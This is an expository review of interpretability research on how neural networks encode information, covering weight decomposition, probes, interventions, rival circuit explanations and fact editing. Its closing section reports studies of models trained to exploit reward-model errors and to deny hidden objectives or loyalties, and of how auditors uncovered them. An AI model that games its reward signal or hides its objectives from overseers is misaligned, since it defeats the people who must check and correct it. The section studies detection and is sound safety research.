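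Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs Smith extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step algorithm from a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences. In GPT-2 small, a real but very small language model from 2019, they located components linked to concepts such as golf and basketball. This is progress, but finding components for individual concepts is much easier than accounting for all of a model's weights.

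### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also train networks whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For a particular task, they removed every part of the network that wasn't needed to perform it.

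One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The remaining circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron responds to any quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit could do the task on its own, and the network failed when the team removed it.

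The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is the most complete account of weights in any of these language models, but it applies to models trained to be readable. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have only preliminary results for linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones. Their work shows that a network can do such tasks with tidy circuits, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

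### Networks that may not be tidy

Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often produces the opposite. They compared small networks that output the same picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The team trained the others with gradient descent to reproduce the final evolved pictures.

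Each network calculates the brightness of a point from its position, so the team could display each neuron's output as a picture. The evolved skull network had orderly parts. Changing one of its weights could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. Similar changes to the networks trained by gradient descent distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of encoding a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes what should be one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in separate pieces, and entangled because it mixes things that should be independent.

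They suspect, but have not shown, that large models have the same problem, which could make them less creative and less able to keep learning. The networks in the comparison are tiny, and each had only one picture to reproduce, so nothing made gradient descent favor a solution that would also work for a skull with its mouth open. The addition network, which had to answer new sums, did learn a tidy method. Still, the comparison is a reason not to infer a tidy encoding from correct answers, because the outputs in each pair were practically identical.

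### Do different models converge?

If every model encoded information in its own way, researchers would have to start again with each one. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, they hope that similar features and circuits recur across models, because they might then be able to apply what they learn from small networks to large ones. The paper treats this idea, called universality, as an unproven hypothesis. Simon and colleagues are more confident and count shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

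Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To compare two models, they checked whether the same items are neighbours in both. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, one can list the ten photographs most similar to each photograph according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of these neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was about 16%, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong or weak.

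In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute part of the evidence that models' representations converge. They showed that a model's size alone can raise its similarity scores. To correct for this, they measured how similar models appear when the pairing of items is shuffled, so that there is no real match. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

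Models that all learn from text may have more in common. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two sets of representations shared only local neighbourhoods. But even a perfect match would show only that two networks treat the same texts as similar, and they could still compute with their representations in different ways.

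### The parts with good evidence

Findings from different models do not automatically combine into one description, so the type of network matters as much as the finding.

| Part of the form | Where the evidence is good | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Many features are directions | Othello networks and many language models | How many features are not |
| Features share dimensions | Toy networks, by direct inspection | Whether superposition is the right account of large models |
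| Some features need several directions | Number helices in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights | How the weights transform them |
| Many computations share word-linked directions | Several Claude models and Qwen 3.6 27B | What the other 90% or more of the variation holds |
| Feed-forward layers match patterns and add information | Language models from 2021 to 2023 | How they store a particular fact |
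| Weights divide into simple components | Toy networks, and circuits in models trained to be sparse | Whether ordinary large models divide in this way |

Researchers therefore know more about where to look for information in activations than about how weights produce and use it. For ordinary language models, the finding in the first row is the best supported, and it holds across models of very different sizes and designs. But it explains little about how any particular model works, just as knowing that a program has a heap explains little about what the program does.

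## How a claimed description of an encoding is tested

Most claims about encodings rest on two kinds of experiment. Researchers train a probe to read a property from a network's activations, or they change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Either kind can give the expected result even when the proposed description is wrong.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

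Suppose the clock network had a third activation, equal to 1 when somebody typed the time in capital letters and 0 otherwise, and the next layer multiplied it by zero. A probe could detect capital letters perfectly from this activation, but deleting the activation would not change the network's answers.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that an outsider can decode from information that later steps in the network use. They cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property does not necessarily track how much that property matters to a model's behaviour. Similarly, scientists can decode the category of an object from activity across much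 of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

A probe alone therefore can't establish how a network encodes something, so the interventions on the Othello network mattered more than the accuracy of the probes.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Deleting the circles would ruin a network's answers whether it adds by the Clock method or the Pizza method. To tell the two apart, Zhong and colleagues had to test something that differs between the methods, namely whether the scores depend on the difference between the two inputs. More generally, Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then work out which later quantities should change and which should not.

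The size of an effect can also mislead researchers about how important a part is. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. In language models, removing an attention head can instead make it look less important than it was, because later parts of the model partly make up for the loss (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

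Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned of a subtler problem: an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway, one that doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs. In a made-up example, a network has three middle activations, A, B and C. It copies its input into A and C, and B is always 0. The output is 2B + C, so A has no effect. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5.

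A researcher now claims that the network stores its input in the average of A and B. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and adds 2 to both activations, which raises their average from 0.5 to 2.5, its value for an input of 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts. But the network uses C, which the researcher did not change. The test succeeded only because it gave B a value it never has in normal use. Setting A to zero would have exposed the mistake, since the average would have fallen and the output would have stayed the same.

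### Many explanations of one small network

Sometimes several descriptions pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, and counted the explanations that meet the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability.

A made-up network for the same task shows how one set of activations can support two explanations. It computes A = 2x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 2x₂. Later layers output 1 if A + B is 3, and 0 if it is 0 or 6.

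| Switches | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher treats any value of 2 or more as "yes" and concludes that A represents the first switch and B the second. A second researcher treats 1 or more as "yes" for A, but only 3 as "yes" for B, and concludes that A represents "at least one switch is on" and B represents "both are on". Each description fits the activations on all four inputs, and either is enough to work out the correct output.

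Interventions can rule out some such descriptions, but Méloux and colleagues found that many remain. In one network with two layers of three neurons, they identified 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could do the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for sets of neurons where every intervention had the effect that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

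The problem was worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the intervention test.

The disagreement is smaller than these totals suggest. Two circuits count as different if one of them contains a single extra neuron, and two explanations can share an algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. The task is also very simple, with four possible inputs and one binary answer. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model has to do much more with its activations, so fewer rival descriptions may fit it, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten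 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Researchers have also arrived at rival explanations without looking for them. Five objects in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them all in place. Doing one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and several teams have trained networks to identify that single rearrangement. Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements, combined in this way, a group. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition.

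Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks generalise the circle method. In place of points on a circle, they use matrices, tables of numbers that multiply together just as the rearrangements combine. The proposed method has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the two rearrangements a and b into matrices.
2. The neurons multiply these matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
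3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights calculate a score from the matrix for doing the combined rearrangement and undoing c.

With the most important set of matrices in the main network, the score is the number of objects that end up where they started, minus one. If c is right, all five return and the score is 4. If c differs from the right answer by one swap, three return and the score is 2.

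Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their description. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only this part of the scores cut the loss on test pairs by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly the number the two sets of matrices require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron takes only a few values. One of their example neurons in effect checks whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 5. It assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. One rearrangement adds the number of the place to which it moves the object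 from place 1, and the other subtracts the number of the place from which it fills place 5. The result is zero only if these are the same place, which means the object goes from place 1 to place 5.

A total other than zero therefore rules out every answer that moves this object to place 5. But the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so it misses half of these cases, and another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. The network can identify the rearrangement from 25 such checks, one for each pair of places.

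This account predicts that the network would improve without retraining if its neurons used the absolute value of their totals instead of discarding negative ones, because each neuron would then detect both cases. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Flipping the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%. Results like these usually persuade people that an explanation is right.

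Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on a network for which the second account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The account could have failed these tests, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account. In the simplest case, a network uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices move these points around as the rearrangements move the objects. Each neuron measures only a point's position along one line. Because there are five points, this position can take only a few values, as in the second account. Because matrices move the points, the weights also have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. The new account also explains why networks learned one set of four-dimensional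 matrices far more often than another of the same size, because the first set needs five points and 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested their own explanation and Stander and colleagues' explanation by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the right answer leads the others and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 7, the program proves nothing about that input.

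| Method of proof, over 100 networks | Mean accuracy proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Account by Stander and colleagues | 0% | not reported |
| Account by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average over networks, and the program proved an accuracy near 100% for about half of them and nothing for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work the way their account described. This is an advantage of the method, since the poor results showed them which networks they had misunderstood.

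The 0% for the earlier account is harder to judge. A proof may be weak because the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or because it was turned into a program inefficiently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for the earlier account may have been too pessimistic. That account was also a rival to their own, proposed by other people.

Theory has since supported part of the picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a simplified network almost certainly settles on one basic set of matrices (or a closely related pair). The proof assumes units that square their inputs and training on every possible pair, so it does not directly cover the networks in this dispute. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds a simple form of weights that it describes as essentially equivalent to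 the main claim of Wu and colleagues. However, *Math for AI safety* notes that the choice of matrices varies between training runs and that researchers discover it only afterwards.

Much of what the earlier teams observed still stands. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrix structure and the small number of values. The disagreement was about how the neurons combine these to reach an answer. Nobody could have settled the disagreement from the recipe or the networks' answers, because the recipe was the same whichever account was correct and the answers were almost always right.

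### Readable features in untrained models

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder for a large model by how easily people or other models can interpret its entries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined whether ease of interpretation shows that the entries reflect anything the large model has learned, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

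Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. For each of 100 entries per autoencoder, another language model read texts that activated the entry and wrote a description of it. A language model then used the description to judge whether marked words had activated the entry. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions were very similar. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word had a new random embedding.

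A network with random weights cannot contain knowledge of grammar or geography, but if a word always enters it as the same list of numbers, it can pass on a recognisable trace of that word. An entry that responds to the word "river" is then easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

In the later layers of the trained models, entries became less tied to particular words, while those of the random models stayed close to single words. The interpretability score did not measure this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something in trained models. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing there. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

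Researchers can also randomize part of the autoencoder itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions that keep one part frozen at its random starting values. On a test that uses the five best dictionary entries to detect a property, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse. A version whose dictionary could change only slightly from its random starting values preserved the language model's predictions about as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and sometimes better. So a dictionary can score well on standard tests without containing the directions the model uses.

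### Does a description have to be unique?

Some philosophers and researchers think it is a mistake to search for a single correct description. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one real level. Similarly, they argue, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. A larger dictionary that splits one entry into several may be describing the network in more detail rather than making an error.

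Méloux and colleagues point to a related case in physics, where the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They also cite researchers who defended a method against Makelov and colleagues by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control a model.

Two descriptions of the same encoding can both be right, but only if they are compatible. The clock network's hour can be described as an angle or as a pair of coordinates, and researchers can use either. But "A represents the first switch" and "A represents whether at least one switch is on" describe the same activation at the same level and imply different results if someone changes it. Méloux and colleagues restricted their study to explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so differences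 in level cannot account for their results.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose criteria for choosing between rival explanations. Besides fitting the data, a good explanation should be simple, connect separate observations, succeed on new cases and be hard to adjust after a failed prediction. They use the dispute over rearrangements as an example and recommend proofs like those of Wu and colleagues as promising. (Jaburi also co-wrote that paper.) The criteria are sensible, although simplicity is hard to apply. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

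Researchers can also look for what rival descriptions have in common. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different individual features that still occupy the same subspace, or group of directions. A claim about the subspace would then be safer than a claim about any one feature.

### Editing a fact

If a description is judged by its usefulness, researchers need to show that it helps with a task. One of the earliest such tasks was changing a single fact in a language model. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls facts such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They added noise to the model's representation of the tower so that it answered incorrectly, then restored the original activations at one point at a time to see where this recovered the correct answer. This method, called causal tracing, pointed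 to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. They could then make the model say the tower was in Rome by editing weights in those layers.

The edit's success is weaker evidence for the location than it seemed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) edited facts at many layers and found that edits also worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. The tracing results for a fact were essentially no help in predicting where an edit of it would succeed, and knowing only which layer was edited was a far better guide.

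This makes sense if an edit overrides the old fact instead of rewriting it where it is stored. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough signal for "Rome" can determine the output from any of several layers. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found where the original fact is stored. Here, knowing where tracing located a fact added almost nothing to what trial and error showed.

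Guo and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They tried to remove or change facts by training only selected parts of a model, and compared ways of choosing the parts. Choosing the feed-forward layers that look up facts about a subject worked better than choosing parts mainly by their effect on the output. The changes held up better when they rephrased the question, and the original facts were harder to restore by further training. In this case, knowing what the parts do was more useful than knowing only which parts matter.

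### Finding what a model has been trained to do

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could discover an objective that a model's behaviour did not make obvious. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even by exploiting the reward model's supposed errors. For example, training documents claimed that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the language model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. The language model did not disclose its objective when asked.

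Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour.

The result is good evidence that behaviour alone was not enough for that team in the time available. It is much weaker evidence about encodings, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data are part of how the model was trained, and they included documents describing the errors it had learned to exploit. A team could learn a great deal from those documents without examining any activations. A cleaner experiment would give one team only the weights and another only the data.

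In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a more direct comparison. The team tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few entries from a sparse autoencoder did noticeably worse on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority afterwards.

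The successful probe still used the model's activations, so access to the model's internals was useful. Trying to describe those activations with a readable dictionary reduced performance. A person can build a good detector without knowing what else the activations encode.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) compared more methods using *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that they deny when asked. An automated investigator tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that used the models' internal activations sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts.

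However, this comparison favours behavioural testing, because somebody designed each hidden behaviour and a suitable prompt can reveal it. Internal methods might have a greater advantage with a behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody thinks to try. A fair test of that is difficult to build, because whoever marks the investigators' answers must already know about the behaviour.
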